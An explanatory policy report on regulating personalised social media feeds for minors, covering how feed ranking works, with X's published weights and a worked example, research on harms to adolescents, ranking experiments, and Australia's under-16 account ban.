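# Regulating personalised social media feeds for minors: account bans, feed limits, user-chosen ranking and interoperability

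## How a personalised feed works and where rules can act on it

A social media feed is the scrolling list of posts that appears when someone opens an app such as Instagram, TikTok or X. On the largest platforms the feed is usually personalised, meaning that software selects and orders the posts for each user from data about that user, chiefly what they have watched, liked, shared and followed. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan traces how feeds came to work this way. Early users of Facebook and Twitter (now X) saw posts from the accounts they subscribed to. Resharing then let posts spread from person to person, and since the 2010s platforms have moved towards choosing posts by predicted interest, regardless of who wrote them. Twitter began ranking its feed in 2016. TikTok, which ByteDance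 launched that year, made recommendation the core of the product.

Lawmakers worried about social media's effects on children have taken different approaches. Australia has barred under-16s from holding accounts on the main platforms since December 2025, and Britain plans a ban for May 2027. New York and California passed laws in 2024 that let minors keep their accounts but restrict personalised feeds for them. Other proposals would let users choose who ranks their feed, or would open the platforms to outside software that can rank it. *Fixing the Feeds* (Cooper and Arnao, 2025) counted more than 75 American bills on the design of algorithms since 2023, over a dozen of which had become law.

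Which approach makes sense depends largely on what causes the harms. If the cause is personalised ranking, which is a fairly specific part of how a platform works, a law could change the ranking and let children keep their accounts. Changing the ranking won't reduce harms that come from something else about social media.

### From billions of posts to one screen

Meta's *Instagram Feed Recommendations AI system*, a page for ordinary users, explains that the system gathers posts, analyses signals about them, and then ranks them. The engineers' accounts are longer but describe the same basic process.

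The platform first gathers candidate posts, because no platform can score billions of posts each time somebody opens the app. On Instagram's Explore page, a tab of recommended posts, Meta (2023) runs several "sources" that each pick out a few hundred candidates. Some are simple, such as trending posts or posts that are popular locally. Others look for posts similar to ones the user has liked or saved. The most elaborate source is a pair of neural networks called two towers. One network turns what the company knows about the user into a list of numbers, and the other does the same for each post. Training adjusts both networks until a user's numbers are close to those of posts the user is likely to engage with, so the system can find candidates by looking up the nearest posts. X (2026) describes a similar system in the text accompanying its published code. One source supplies recent posts from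 accounts the user follows, and a two-tower model searches posts from all other accounts.

Next the system predicts how the user would react to each candidate post. On Explore, a light model first cuts thousands of posts to the best 100. A heavier model then estimates the probability that the user will click, like, and so on, including reactions the company would rather avoid, such as tapping "see less". X listed fifteen such actions in May 2026, from liking a post to reporting it. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post on the fuller code that X released in August, puts the number of predictions at about sixty.

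The predictions are based mostly on behaviour. Narayanan explains that the system predicts how a user will react to a post from how similar users reacted to similar posts. Age, language and location help when a user is new, but they quickly become less important as the record of behaviour grows. He estimates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years leaves a record of over half a million videos. The software can also infer age or gender from such a record without anyone intending it to, which matters when a law depends on a user's age. Despite all this data, the predictions about any one person are poor, though Narayanan argues that they are accurate in aggregate. On most platforms, users engage with fewer than 1% of the posts recommended to them, and on TikTok with a little over 5%.

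Then the system combines the predictions into a single number:

score(user, post) = Σ weight(action) × P(action | user, post)

The platform scores a post by estimating the probability that the user will take each possible action on seeing it, multiplying each probability by a weight, and adding up the results. Unwelcome actions have negative weights. Ranking is engagement-based when the weighted actions are things like clicking, liking, watching, commenting and sharing. The model learns the probabilities from data, but the company chooses the weights. Meta tunes its weights partly through automated experiments. Staff choose a metric to raise and set limits on how far other metrics may fall, and software searches for settings that fit, sometimes for more than a month.

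The weights X uses to rank posts have been public since 13 August 2026. Copying a post's link has 40 times the weight of a like, as reported in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times a like"; Antipov, 2026). The published weights were 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply and −234 for a report. Each weight multiplies the predicted chance that a particular viewer will take that action, not the number of people who have already taken it. If the model gives a viewer a one-in-a-thousand chance of reporting a post, the post loses 0.234 points in that viewer's feed. One report therefore doesn't cancel 468 likes, as people soon concluded by dividing 234 by 0.5. Reports are also far rarer than likes, so they need a large weight to affect the ranking at all, which makes a large weight weak evidence of what the company values most.

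The weights also change. By early December, a like was worth 0.708 and "not interested" had gone from −43.2 in August to −55.72, according to *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread by Mick, a user who reads each release. Twitter published an earlier set of weights in 2023, and Narayanan noted in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* that the company had updated the file once since releasing it. Any rule that fixed particular weights would have to account for such frequent changes.

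Before scoring posts, X drops duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, and anything from blocked accounts or with muted words. After scoring, it removes spam, violent material and deleted posts. X also lowers some scores, which can change the order of the feed. In the August code, a second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score and a third keeps 43.75%, while a post from an account the user doesn't follow keeps 75%. Of a few thousand candidates, X keeps 50 after scoring and shows the user 35.

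Nobody outside X can confirm that the company runs the code it published, as readers complained under Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. Real platforms are also more complicated than any diagram. Meta's *Journey to 1000 models* (2025) describes how the models behind Instagram's recommendations became so numerous that the company needed a central register to track them. But the descriptions from X, Meta and Narayanan agree closely enough to leave little doubt about the general design.

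### Five posts, four orders

Suppose a fifteen-year-old, Maya, opens an app that has only five posts to show her. The platform assigns a weight of 1 to a like, 10 to a comment, 20 to a share and −50 to "not interested". All the figures below are invented, and the probabilities are higher than real ones to make the sums easier to follow.

| Post | Does Maya follow the author? | Age | Likes so far | P(like) | P(comment) | P(share) | P("not interested") | Score |
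|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend's school-trip photo | Yes | 3 hours | 40 | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.002 | 1.30 |
| Stranger's prank video | No | 20 hours | 900,000 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.010 | 1.05 |
| Football club's team news | Yes | 30 minutes | 12,000 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.004 | 0.20 |
| Stranger's diet video | No | 9 hours | 300,000 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.012 | 1.70 |
| Cousin's revision tips | Yes | 6 hours | 15 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.60 |

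The diet video's score, for instance, is 0.20 + (10 × 0.05) + (20 × 0.08) − (50 × 0.012), or 1.70. Maya is only half as likely to like the video as her friend's photo, but she is much more likely to share it, and this platform gives shares a lot of weight.

The same posts can be ordered in other ways. A chronological feed shows posts from accounts the user follows, newest first. A popularity feed sorts everything by total likes and doesn't use a profile of Maya, so it is one kind of non-profiled feed. In the third ordering, Maya has picked a ranker run by an outside group. It leaves out posts labelled as dieting, puts posts from people who follow her back at the top, and shows the newest first within each group.

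| Ordered by | What Maya sees, from the top | Data about Maya |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted engagement | Diet video, friend's photo, prank video, cousin's tips, team news | Her past behaviour and the accounts she follows |
| Time | Team news, friend's photo, cousin's tips | The accounts she follows |
| Popularity without a profile | Prank video, diet video, team news, friend's photo, cousin's tips | None |
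| The ranker she chose | Friend's photo, cousin's tips, team news, prank video | The accounts she follows, who follows her back, and her choice of ranker |

Each method puts a different post first. The diet video is the one to watch. It tops the personalised feed, but taking away the profile only moves it down to second place, because plenty of other people liked it too. It vanishes from the chronological feed for a reason that has nothing to do with dieting: Maya does not follow the person who made it. If she did, it would be there. The chosen ranker removes it on purpose, though only if somebody has labelled it correctly, and Maya could just as well have chosen a ranker that chases engagement harder than the platform does. (With billions of posts in the pool and not five, the popularity feed would never get as far down as her friend and her cousin.)

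The platform could also keep all its data about Maya and change how it scores posts. If it set the weight on sharing to zero, the order would become friend's photo, cousin's tips, diet video, team news, prank video. X's discount on strangers' posts would alone move the diet video out of first place, by cutting its score from 1.70 to 1.275 (0.75 × 1.70), just under the 1.30 of the friend's photo. A fully personalised feed can therefore look quite different depending on what the company sets the software to maximise.

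Debates about "the algorithm" can easily miss the difference between the data a system uses about the user and the goal it is designed to optimise. Legislation has mostly targeted the use of data. *The Case for Mandating Finer-Grained Control Over Social Media Algorithms* (Diab, 2024) points out that the New York and California laws restrict feeds that draw on information about the user or the user's device, but leave other kinds of algorithmic ordering alone.

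### Features that sit beside the ranking

Laws about feeds often also cover app features that don't require personalisation. Infinite scroll loads more posts whenever the user nears the bottom of the page. Autoplay starts the next video without a tap. Notifications prompt the user to return to the app, like counts show everyone how many people liked a post, and direct messages let users talk privately. An app could combine all of these with a strictly chronological feed, or it could personalise its feed but stop it after twenty posts and send no notifications.

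The boundary between interface features and ranking is not always clear, because some of these features have their own recommender. Cooper and Arnao list notifications and autoplay among the places where platforms use one. Starting a video automatically is an interface feature, but choosing which video to start is ranking, so a ban on autoplay would not restrict how the platform ranks videos. Similarly, a platform that hides like counts can still use every like in its predictions.

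Social media companies have hired hundreds of psychologists, but according to Narayanan their expertise is useful mainly for designing the interface, and the ranking is largely limited to finding patterns in behavioural data. If he is right, some of the most deliberate efforts to hold a user's attention lie outside the ranking. A study linking hours on social media to poor sleep or low mood has therefore measured use of the whole product, including its interface. Isolating the part due to ranking takes an experiment that changes only the ranking.

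### The layers of a service, and six remedies

A social media service can be described as a stack of layers. The bottom layer is storage, the servers that hold the posts. The social graph records who follows or befriends whom. Ranking draws on both to order the posts. The interface is what the user sees and touches, including infinite scroll and autoplay. Moderation, the rules for removing or hiding posts, runs alongside these layers.

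Today one company usually supplies all of these, but they can be separated. *A New Framework for Understanding Algorithmic Feeds and How to Fix Them* (Edelson, 2025) treats the social graph and the feed algorithm as separate components. ActivityPub, a shared technical standard that Mastodon and Threads use, opens the social graph to other services. The example of TikTok suggests that a modern service may hardly need a social graph. Bluesky, a smaller rival to X, lets users pick ranking algorithms that other people have made. X has opened only its ranking code. Outsiders can read it and run parts of it, but the live posts and the users are still at X.

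Moderation and ranking are the hardest pair to separate. Platforms increasingly score each post on how likely it is to be, for example, hate speech, and show high-scoring posts to fewer people without deleting them. Narayanan observes that this blurs the line between moderating and recommending. X keeps a separate set of visibility rules, but they are stricter for posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, so a post can reach an account's followers but no one else.

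The six remedies under discussion act on different parts of this stack.

| Remedy | What it is | Where it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Account ban | A law stops people below a set age from holding accounts on covered platforms. The service itself stays the same for everyone older. | Access to the account, and so to everything that depends on having one |
| Feed limit | A law lets minors keep their accounts but forbids or restricts personalised feeds for them. The platform has to order their posts some other way, for example by time or by popularity. | Ranking: the data it may use |
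| Off switch | Users have a right to turn personalised ranking off while keeping their accounts. Those who leave the switch alone keep the feed they had. | Ranking, through a control in the interface |
| Duty to rank differently | The platform may go on personalising, but the law sets requirements for what the ranking aims at, or for how the company tests and discloses it. The likeliest thing to change is the weights. | Ranking: its goal |
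| Ranking provider | A party other than the platform orders the feed, at the user's choice; the literature also calls this middleware. The platform still stores the posts and runs the accounts. | Ranking, in another party's hands |
| Interoperability or self-hosting | Interoperability is the technical ability, or legal duty, of one service to exchange posts, contacts or functions with another. A self-hosted feed goes further, with software that the user, or someone the user trusts, runs to collect and order the posts. | Storage and social graph, which open to outsiders; ranking and interface can then move elsewhere |

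These rules also differ in how they affect the score formula. A feed limit removes the user from the probabilities, so the platform can no longer predict what a particular child would do. An off switch lets the user decide whether to make that change. A duty to rank differently changes the weights, or replaces short-term reactions with a better measure of what people value. With a ranking provider or a self-hosted feed, someone other than the platform writes the formula. An account ban leaves the formula unchanged.

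Some existing controls that appear to turn personalisation off only adjust it. Meta's *Instagram Explore AI system* tells users that they can mark a post "Not Interested" or use "Tune Your Algorithm" to ask for more or less of a topic. Each use of these controls also gives the platform a little more information about the user.

Actual proposals also mix the categories. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds*, the fullest statement of a duty to rank differently, would have platforms publish their weights, offer a choice of recommender systems, and by default rank minors' feeds for what the institute calls long-term value. It would also require platforms to run experiments of a year or more in which some users are exempt from design changes, for comparison with everyone else. But where a platform knows too little about what is of long-term value to minors, they would get a non-personalised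 feed by default, which is much the same result as a feed limit.

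## Evidence on whether ranking is what harms young people

Many lawmakers already regard the personalised feed as the main problem. *AB 1709 (Lowenthal)* (2026), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of a bill to keep under-16s off platforms with such feeds, quotes another committee's list of features that drive children's excessive use. That committee included like counts and notifications, but called feeds built on a user's own data the "biggest and most central of them all".

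The argument for changing children's feeds while leaving their accounts alone assumes that some social media use harms minors, that personalised ranking causes a substantial part of that harm, and that removing the ranking would reduce the harm without adding a worse one. Researchers have studied the harm at length, but they know much less about how much of it ranking causes, and almost nobody has tested how removing ranking affects minors.

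### Whether social media harms minors

*Social media is harming adolescents* (Haidt and Rausch, 2026) is the longest recent argument for the claim in its title. Jonathan Haidt, the psychologist who wrote *The Anxious Generation*, and Rausch openly present themselves as prosecutors. They distinguish direct harms, such as sexual extortion, bullying and drug dealing, from indirect ones, such as a gradual rise in a teenager's anxiety or depression. Hardly anyone disputes that the direct harms happen often, but academics disagree about the indirect ones.

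Among 10,904 British 14-year-olds, those who spent five or more hours a day on social media were about twice as likely to meet the criteria for depression as those who spent less than one. But this may be because unhappy teenagers use their phones more, and the size of the link depends heavily on which outcome researchers measure. Jeff Hancock and colleagues pooled 226 studies in 2022 and found almost no correlation (0.01) between social media use and a broad measure of wellbeing. The correlation was 0.13 for depression and 0.18 for anxiety, which means social media use is associated with about 2% and 3% of the variation between people. Haidt and Rausch think the broad measure hides the harm because it mixes depression and anxiety with other things, such as social wellbeing.

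Some comparisons make social media look less important. In 47-country figures from Commbox's *World Happiness Report 2026*, moving from a weak to a strong sense of belonging at school is associated with a gain in life satisfaction six times as large as moving from heavy to light social media use. For girls in the UK and Ireland, it is four times as large. But the Happier Lives Institute's *World Happiness Report 2026* reports a steep drop in girls' life satisfaction at seven or more hours of use a day, steepest in English-speaking countries, so an average over all users may hide large differences between them.

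Following the same teenagers over time helps to show whether heavy social media use comes before mental health problems or after them. In a study of 6,595 Americans aged 12 to 15, heavy use predicted later symptoms of anxiety and depression. Candice Odgers, a psychologist who doubts the case against social media, argued in *Nature* that such links arise because young people who already have problems use the platforms more, or differently. Haidt and Rausch reply that the three studies she cites don't support her, though they accept that some research finds effects in both directions.

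Randomised trials provide better evidence of causation. One review pooled 32 trials of cutting down on or quitting social media, with 5,544 participants. Depression improved by 0.19 standard deviations, anxiety by 0.28 and wellbeing by 0.22. (A standard deviation measures the spread of people's scores, and researchers usually call 0.2 a small effect.) The psychologist Chris Ferguson pooled 27 studies and found an average effect of 0.088, with a confidence interval from −0.018 to 0.197. He concluded that the trials undermine the claim that social media causes harm. Critics who reanalysed his data found that breaks of under a week made people feel worse (−0.175), while longer ones made them feel better (0.156). Withdrawal would explain that pattern, but some of it might be due to chance, since the critics split up the trials after the results were in.

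Haidt and Rausch illustrate what a wellbeing gain of 0.22 standard deviations could mean, using a questionnaire with an average score of 51 and a standard deviation of 7, on which a score below 41 suggests clinical depression. If scores follow a bell curve, about 7.7% of people score below 41. Raising everyone's score by 0.22 standard deviations would reduce that share to about 5%, so about a third fewer people would score in the depressed range. The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that the worst-off improve as much as everyone else and that an effect seen over a few weeks in volunteers would last.

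Felton (2026) points out that these trials typically take one person off social media while her friends stay on it, whereas critics of social media are worried about what happened when nearly every teenager joined. In research that Haidt and Rausch describe, American college students wanted an average of $59 to give up TikTok for a month, but would have paid to be rid of it if most of their fellow students left too. The small effects found in trials of individuals could therefore understate the effect of a whole school quitting, though this isn't evidence that the effect would be large.

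Expert reports have not settled the matter. Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski (2026), in *Translating scientific evidence into effective policies for health and technology requires care*, compared three prominent reports on social media and adolescent mental health and found that they shared fewer than 1% of their sources. Platformer, in *What a big study of teens says about social media*, notes that one side of the debate is often asking whether social media changed the average teenager's mental health, while the other is asking whether it is safe. A small average effect is compatible with serious harm to a minority. The case against ranking requires only that some use harms some minors, and the evidence for that is good.

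### Which harms ranking could cause

The harms people attribute to social media come about in different ways, and ranking is not equally involved in all of them.

| Alleged harm | How ranking could contribute | What else causes it | Likely role of ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsive use | It keeps finding the post most likely to hold this user | Infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications, friends expecting a reply | Large |
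| Harmful content | It supplies more of a topic once the user has lingered on it | Searches, follows, friends who share it, weak moderation | Large |
| Social comparison | It favours appearance posts if they hold attention | Like counts, filters, friends' own photos | Moderate |
| Lost sleep | It lengthens sessions late at night | A phone in the bedroom, messages, notifications | Indirect, through time spent |
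| Contact from strangers | It can put a child's posts in front of them | Open messaging, public profiles, friend suggestions | Small |

Contact from strangers is the clearest example of a harm that doesn't depend on how a feed is ranked. Snap, which runs Snapchat, was receiving about 10,000 user reports of sexual extortion a month in 2022. Haidt and Rausch blame features that help adults connect with young people they don't know, such as "quick add". Disappearing messages also help bullies. Friend suggestions come from a recommender, but it is not the one that orders the feed, so the same stranger could still message a child whose feed is strictly chronological. California's definition of an addictive feed excludes private messages.

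In a Pew Research Center survey, 45% of American teenagers said that social media hurt how much sleep they get. Cooper and Arnao reason that engagement-based ranking probably contributes by keeping people on the app, which is a sensible inference but not direct evidence. Imperial College's SCAMP study of more than 2,300 London schoolchildren, reported in MediaCat UK's *Study*, found that those who spent over three hours a day on social media were more likely to develop depression and anxiety. Its lead researcher recommended better sleep habits over a ban. The data date from 2014 to 2018, before TikTok took over much of teenagers' viewing. Group chats late at night can also reduce sleep as much as videos do.

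Evidence from Facebook's early years indicates that ranking can't be the only cause of harm. Facebook opened to American colleges in stages between 2004 and 2006, which let economists compare campuses that had it with campuses still waiting. Symptoms of mental illness rose soon after it arrived. Haidt and Rausch cite this as proof of harm, and it is among their better evidence because whole campuses joined at once. But Facebook had little or no personalised ranking at the time, so something else, perhaps comparison with classmates, must have done the damage. Ranking may well have made things worse since then.

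### What TikTok recommends to vulnerable users

To isolate the feed itself, researchers often run audits in which they create fake accounts, make them behave in set ways and record what the platform recommends. For *Seeking Help, Facing Harm* (2026), Jamie, Ghasemian and Hosseinmardi ran 30 new TikTok accounts for the first seven days of January 2026 and collected 8,727 videos. On the first day, half of the accounts searched for phrases such as "I feel depressed and lonely" and half for phrases such as "depression help". After that, the accounts did no more searching and scrolled through 40 videos a day. A language model classified each video by whether it concerned mental health, and software then set the viewing time. Some accounts watched mental health videos for an extra 25 seconds, others skipped them and lingered on everything else, and the rest watched every video for six to eight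 seconds.

Mental health videos grew to about 45% of the feed for accounts that lingered on them, compared with 11–13% for accounts that skipped them and 16–20% for indifferent accounts. An account's searches made little difference to how many of these videos it saw, although accounts that searched for help saw more supportive material. All accounts continued to see videos that the researchers classed as potentially harmful, including some about suicide and self-harm. Most videos in this category were milder, showing relentless positivity or encouraging viewers to diagnose themselves.

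None of the accounts liked or followed anything, and watching harmful videos still tripled or quadrupled their share of the feed compared with skipping them. This difference must come from personalisation, so it is about as direct as evidence on ranking gets. But the accounts were fake, so the study could measure only exposure to these videos and not their effect on mental health. The labelling was also only moderately accurate, scoring about 65% for spotting harmful videos when a human checked a sample of 100. Every account made a search on the first day. The researchers believe a single search has a lasting effect on the feed, but without accounts that never searched, they can't separate that effect from what TikTok shows any new user.

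Audits also date quickly. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) repeated earlier audits and got different results on some points. The earlier audits had found that watching more than three-quarters of a video added little to personalisation, but in the repeat, personalisation kept increasing with watching time. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, found that TikTok's feed responds both to deliberate signals and to passive ones such as watching time. Results conflict on whether minors get any protection. One audit, which Jamie and colleagues cite, found that youth accounts were shown harmful content at nearly the same rate as adult ones. Another, in *Towards an Automated Framework to Audit Youth Safety on TikTok* (2025), found that accounts registered to 13-year-olds were shown it sooner and more often.

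Real users' records fill part of the gap. *TikTok and Eating Disorders* (Griffiths, Hondrogiannis and Brittain, 2026) reviews a growing literature, including an earlier study by Griffiths and colleagues of more than a million videos from users' donated histories. People with eating disorders were only slightly more likely than others to engage actively with dieting videos, yet TikTok showed them far more of these. Both groups spent the same amount of time on the app, so neither a survey that counts hours nor a parent's screen-time report would have shown a difference between them.

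Griffiths and colleagues say it is still unclear whether the extra exposure makes people ill. In several experiments, young women who watched pro-anorexia or dieting videos reported lower body satisfaction straight afterwards. The evidence over longer periods is poor. A study that followed 229 Belgian girls for about nine months found no effect of TikTok use on body image, but it was much too small to detect changes within each girl. Another followed 252 female students for nine weeks and found that disordered eating preceded a rise in engagement with restrictive videos. That is consistent with a loop in which an existing vulnerability leads to more of these videos and they make it worse, but also with a feed that merely reflects an illness already under way.

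For *Algorithmic recommendation and adolescent mental health*, Winstone, Parsonage and colleagues (2026) interviewed 27 British people aged 14 to 19 about screenshots of their TikTok and Instagram recommendations. The interviewees said that their moods shaped the feed and the feed shaped their moods, and they felt little control even when they understood how the system worked. In *Adolescents' Experiences of Social Media Content Types and Wellbeing*, which also draws on 27 interviews, adolescents found both benefits and risks in nearly every type of recommended post. A University of Bristol briefing for the project argues the position in its title, *Protecting adolescent mental health requires regulating algorithms, not just screen time*. Interviews are a good source of hypotheses about how a feed affects somebody, but they can't be used to determine how common the effect is or what the same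 teenager would have felt with a different feed.

### Experiments that changed the ranking

Several teams have tested what different rankings do to people, nearly always with adults and nearly always to study politics.

| Study | Participants | What people saw | Length | What changed | What did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Consenting Facebook and Instagram users, 2020 US election | Chronological feed in place of the usual one | 3 months | Much less time on both platforms; more political and untrustworthy posts; fewer uncivil posts on Facebook | Polarisation, political knowledge, other key attitudes |
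| Milli and colleagues | 806 US adults on Twitter, February 2023 | Top ten posts from the engagement-based feed and ten newest from followed accounts | A survey on each set of posts | Ranked posts left readers angrier (0.27 SD), more anxious (0.12), sadder (0.09) and happier (0.12) | How much people wanted such posts, beyond a slight rise (0.06) |
| Piccardi and colleagues | 1,256 US adults on X, summer 2024 | Usual feed with hostile political posts moved down or up | 10 days, the first three unchanged | Warmth towards the other party (+2.1 or −2.5 points out of 100); anger and sadness while scrolling | Emotions when asked afterwards; likes, reposts, time spent |
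| Gauthier and colleagues | 4,965 US adults on X, summer 2023 | Algorithmic or chronological feed, assigned at random | 7 weeks | Switching the algorithm on raised engagement (0.14 SD) and made views more conservative (0.12) | Wellbeing; polarisation; political views after switching it off |

(SD stands for standard deviations.)

*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) is the oldest of these studies and the one people most often cite to show that chronological feeds achieve little. That is a fair reading of its political findings. But people also spent substantially less time on both platforms without the usual ranking, which suggests that chronological feeds could reduce compulsive use. For a teenager who can't stop scrolling, that result is more relevant than the one about polarisation.

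Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, looked at the posts more closely. Their browser extension collected what Twitter's ranking would have shown each participant, and the participants rated those posts mixed in with the newest ones from accounts they followed. The ranking picked angrier posts, by 0.47 standard deviations. People scarcely preferred its choices overall and liked its political choices less (−0.18). The team then took the roughly twenty posts each person had rated and sorted them by whether the person wanted to see more like them. Anger, sadness and anxiety fell and happiness rose. (So did the share of political posts that agreed with the reader, since many of the unwanted ones came from the other side.)

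Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed people's real feeds in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*. Their browser extension used a language model to score each political post for eight signs of hostility or contempt for democracy, then moved posts that showed at least four. People's anger while scrolling fell by about 5 points on a 100-point scale, and their sadness by nearly 4, when these posts were moved down. Both rose by similar amounts when the feed contained more of them. Most participants (74%) noticed no difference, so it is unlikely that they were just reporting what the researchers hoped for.

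These two studies show that ranking can change how people feel, at least briefly. But in both, the improvement came from changing the goal of the ranking, not from using less data. Piccardi's participants kept a fully personalised feed without the nastier political posts. Milli's reordering used even more information about each person, because it drew on their survey answers. Neither result is evidence that a feed that doesn't use a personal profile would make anyone calmer.

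Only Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, measured wellbeing after people had used a chronological feed for weeks. They paid participants to stay on an assigned feed and, because X lets users choose between feeds, could study switches in both directions. Wellbeing hardly changed in either case. For people who switched the algorithm off, wellbeing was an estimated 0.01 standard deviations lower, and the reported p-value implies a confidence interval from roughly 0.05 lower to 0.03 higher. Trials in which people cut down on social media find a benefit of around 0.2, which is well outside that interval.

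That is a discouraging result for a feed limit, but it doesn't transfer easily to a 13-year-old. The average participant was about 50, X is a place for news and argument, and the study's outcomes were mostly political. Unlike the Facebook and Instagram users, people who lost the algorithmic feed on X also kept using the platform almost as much as before. The experiment was therefore a weak test of whether personalised feeds harm teenagers mainly by taking up their time.

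### Research from inside the companies

The platforms could run better experiments than any of these, and some of their research has become public through whistleblowers and lawsuits. In the best-known example, Project Mercury, Meta and the measurement company Nielsen asked a random group of Facebook users in 2020 to deactivate their accounts for a week. According to Meta's summary, which school districts suing the company obtained in 2025, those who did felt less depressed, anxious and lonely and compared themselves less with others. Meta stopped further work and dismissed the findings as tainted by the "existing media narrative" about the company.

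Some staff evidently disagreed, and one likened burying the results to the tobacco industry's conduct. But Meta's objection has some merit. People know when they have quit Facebook, and those who have read that it is bad for them may report feeling better for that reason alone. Every trial of quitting has this weakness. Even if the improvement was real, Mercury can't show which part of Facebook was responsible, because it removed the feed, messages, notifications and contact with friends there all at once for a week.

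Other documents record what users and professionals believe. In a six-country Meta study, one in three teenage girls said Instagram made their body image issues worse, while 22% said it improved them. In a survey of 50,590 users in ten countries, 37% of teenage girls often or always saw posts that made them feel worse about their bodies, compared with 26% of all users. Arturo Béjar led a company survey of more than 200,000 people, in which 13% of Instagram users aged 13 to 15 had received unwanted sexual advances in the past week and 28% had seen bullying. In a Meta survey of more than 1,000 clinicians, 81% said social media worsens their patients' anxiety disorders.

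Little of this evidence is about ranking. A TikTok executive wrote that children watch because the algorithm is "really good", and worried about what it displaces, including sleep, meals and looking people in the eye. An internal TikTok research group linked compulsive use to anxiety and to loss of memory and empathy. These remarks support the idea that ranking drives compulsive use, and they come from people with no motive to exaggerate it. However, they are only remarks, and lawyers suing the companies selected most of them from much larger collections.

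The documents have had consequences in court, where a jury found Meta and Google liable for harming the mental health of young users, as WellBeing International's *World Happiness Report* notes. The verdict doesn't measure how much of that harm came from ranking. The full results of the companies' internal tests on teenagers' feeds, with sample sizes and effects, would help, but the published extracts contain very little of this information.

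### Whether removing the ranking would help

TikTok showed more videos about depression to accounts that lingered on them. A feed without a profile could not do this, because it would have no record of the lingering. That might be a real relief for a teenager with an eating disorder whose feed has filled up with dieting videos, and it is the best reason to expect a feed limit to do some good.

Accounts that skipped mental health videos got fewer of them than accounts that treated all videos alike, so personalisation also lets users see less of something. Without a profile, they would mostly lose that ability, unless the platform is still allowed to act on explicit requests. Popular harmful posts would stay in a feed sorted by popularity, as the diet video did for Maya. The supportive material that help-seeking accounts received might also become harder to find.

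Chronological feeds have problems of their own. Guess and colleagues found that they contained more political and untrustworthy posts on both platforms. Cooper and Arnao add that these feeds may expose users to more abuse, and that they reward whoever posts most often, including spammers. Tech Policy Press, in *What can we learn from the first studies*, concluded from the Meta experiments that chronological feeds may not improve social media. For a 14-year-old, seeing more political news is hardly a worse harm than compulsive use, though seeing more unreliable health advice could be. In its favour, the chronological feed on Facebook contained fewer uncivil posts.

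Timing may matter more than any of these trade-offs. In the X experiment, switching the algorithm on changed people's political views, but switching it off did not change them back. Gauthier and colleagues attribute part of this difference to people following conservative activists whom the algorithm had shown them, then continuing to see those accounts in the chronological feed. They caution that people who had already chosen a chronological feed may also differ in ways they couldn't measure. If the same is true of teenagers' feeds, a 15-year-old who has spent three years following fitness influencers suggested by TikTok would still see them in a chronological feed, whereas a child who had never had a personalised feed would not have built up those follows. A short trial on existing users could therefore find almost no effect, but that would be weak evidence of how the law would affect the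 next generation of users.

A law would also change every child's feed at once, so Felton's point about quitting applies here too. Friends would see the same posts at roughly the same time, and people who make videos for teenagers would have to adapt. Milli and colleagues note that if Twitter users have learned to write what the ranking rewards, even the chronological feed is full of posts written for the algorithm. Experiments that alter a few hundred people's feeds don't capture any of this, and it could make the real effect of a law larger or smaller than they suggest.

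The obvious experiment is to give some teenagers a non-personalised feed, leave others with the usual one and measure sleep, mood and time spent over several months. Nobody appears to have published one. Recent trials with adolescents, some finished and one due to run into 2027 or later, instead restrict how much they use social media, or how easily they can open it:

- Born in Bradford's *The IRL trial* is recruiting 4,000 English pupils aged 12 to 15, some of whom will have an app that limits their social media use. The full trial was due to start in autumn 2026. Its registration, ISRCTN's *The In Real Life (IRL) Trial*, gives anxiety as the main outcome.
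- Another British school trial, which ISRCTN also lists, tested an app called NOMO between November 2025 and February 2026, with life satisfaction and sleep among its outcomes.
- In *Disrupting Digital Habits Among Danish Adolescence*, researchers added a moment of decision each time 269 teenagers opened an app, to see whether it would interrupt habitual use.
- *A Pilot Randomised Trial on Smartphone and Social Media Abstinence* describes a test of 21 days without smartphones or social media on 82 British adolescents.

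The British government has also tried restrictions. Savanta's *Social Media Intervention Research 2026* (2026) followed 13- to 17-year-olds who accepted a limit of 15 minutes a day, a curfew from 9pm to 7am, or the removal of their apps. The findings rely on what a small sample reported about themselves, and Savanta cautions in the final report, *Social media restriction pilots*, that they can't establish cause and effect. All these trials will help governments judge curfews, time limits and perhaps account bans, but in each of them a teenager who opens TikTok still gets the feed that TikTok has ranked.

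## Banning social media accounts below a minimum age

An account ban is a much bigger change than any of those trials because it applies to a whole age group at once and has no end date. Australia imposed the first national ban on 10 December 2025. Britain's is due to start on 26 May 2027, but it will cover only platforms with certain features, so a company could avoid it by redesigning its product.

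### How the Australian law works

Part 4A of Australia's Online Safety Act 2021 requires covered platforms to take "reasonable steps" to prevent people under 16 from having accounts, as eSafety, the country's online safety regulator, explains in *Early days, early insights* (2026). The law places this duty on companies, not on children or their parents.

Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) studied the Australian law before planning its own ban. According to DSIT's *Growing up in the online world* (2026), a progress statement from June, the commissioner considers that the law covers a service if it meets all of these conditions:

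- Social interaction online between two or more people is the service's sole purpose or a significant one.
- Users can link to or interact with some or all other users, for instance by sending a friend request.
- Users can post material.
- The service has a recommender feature, such as an algorithmic feed, or a "logged-in feature", which means an endless feed, a feedback feature or a time-limited feature. It may have both.
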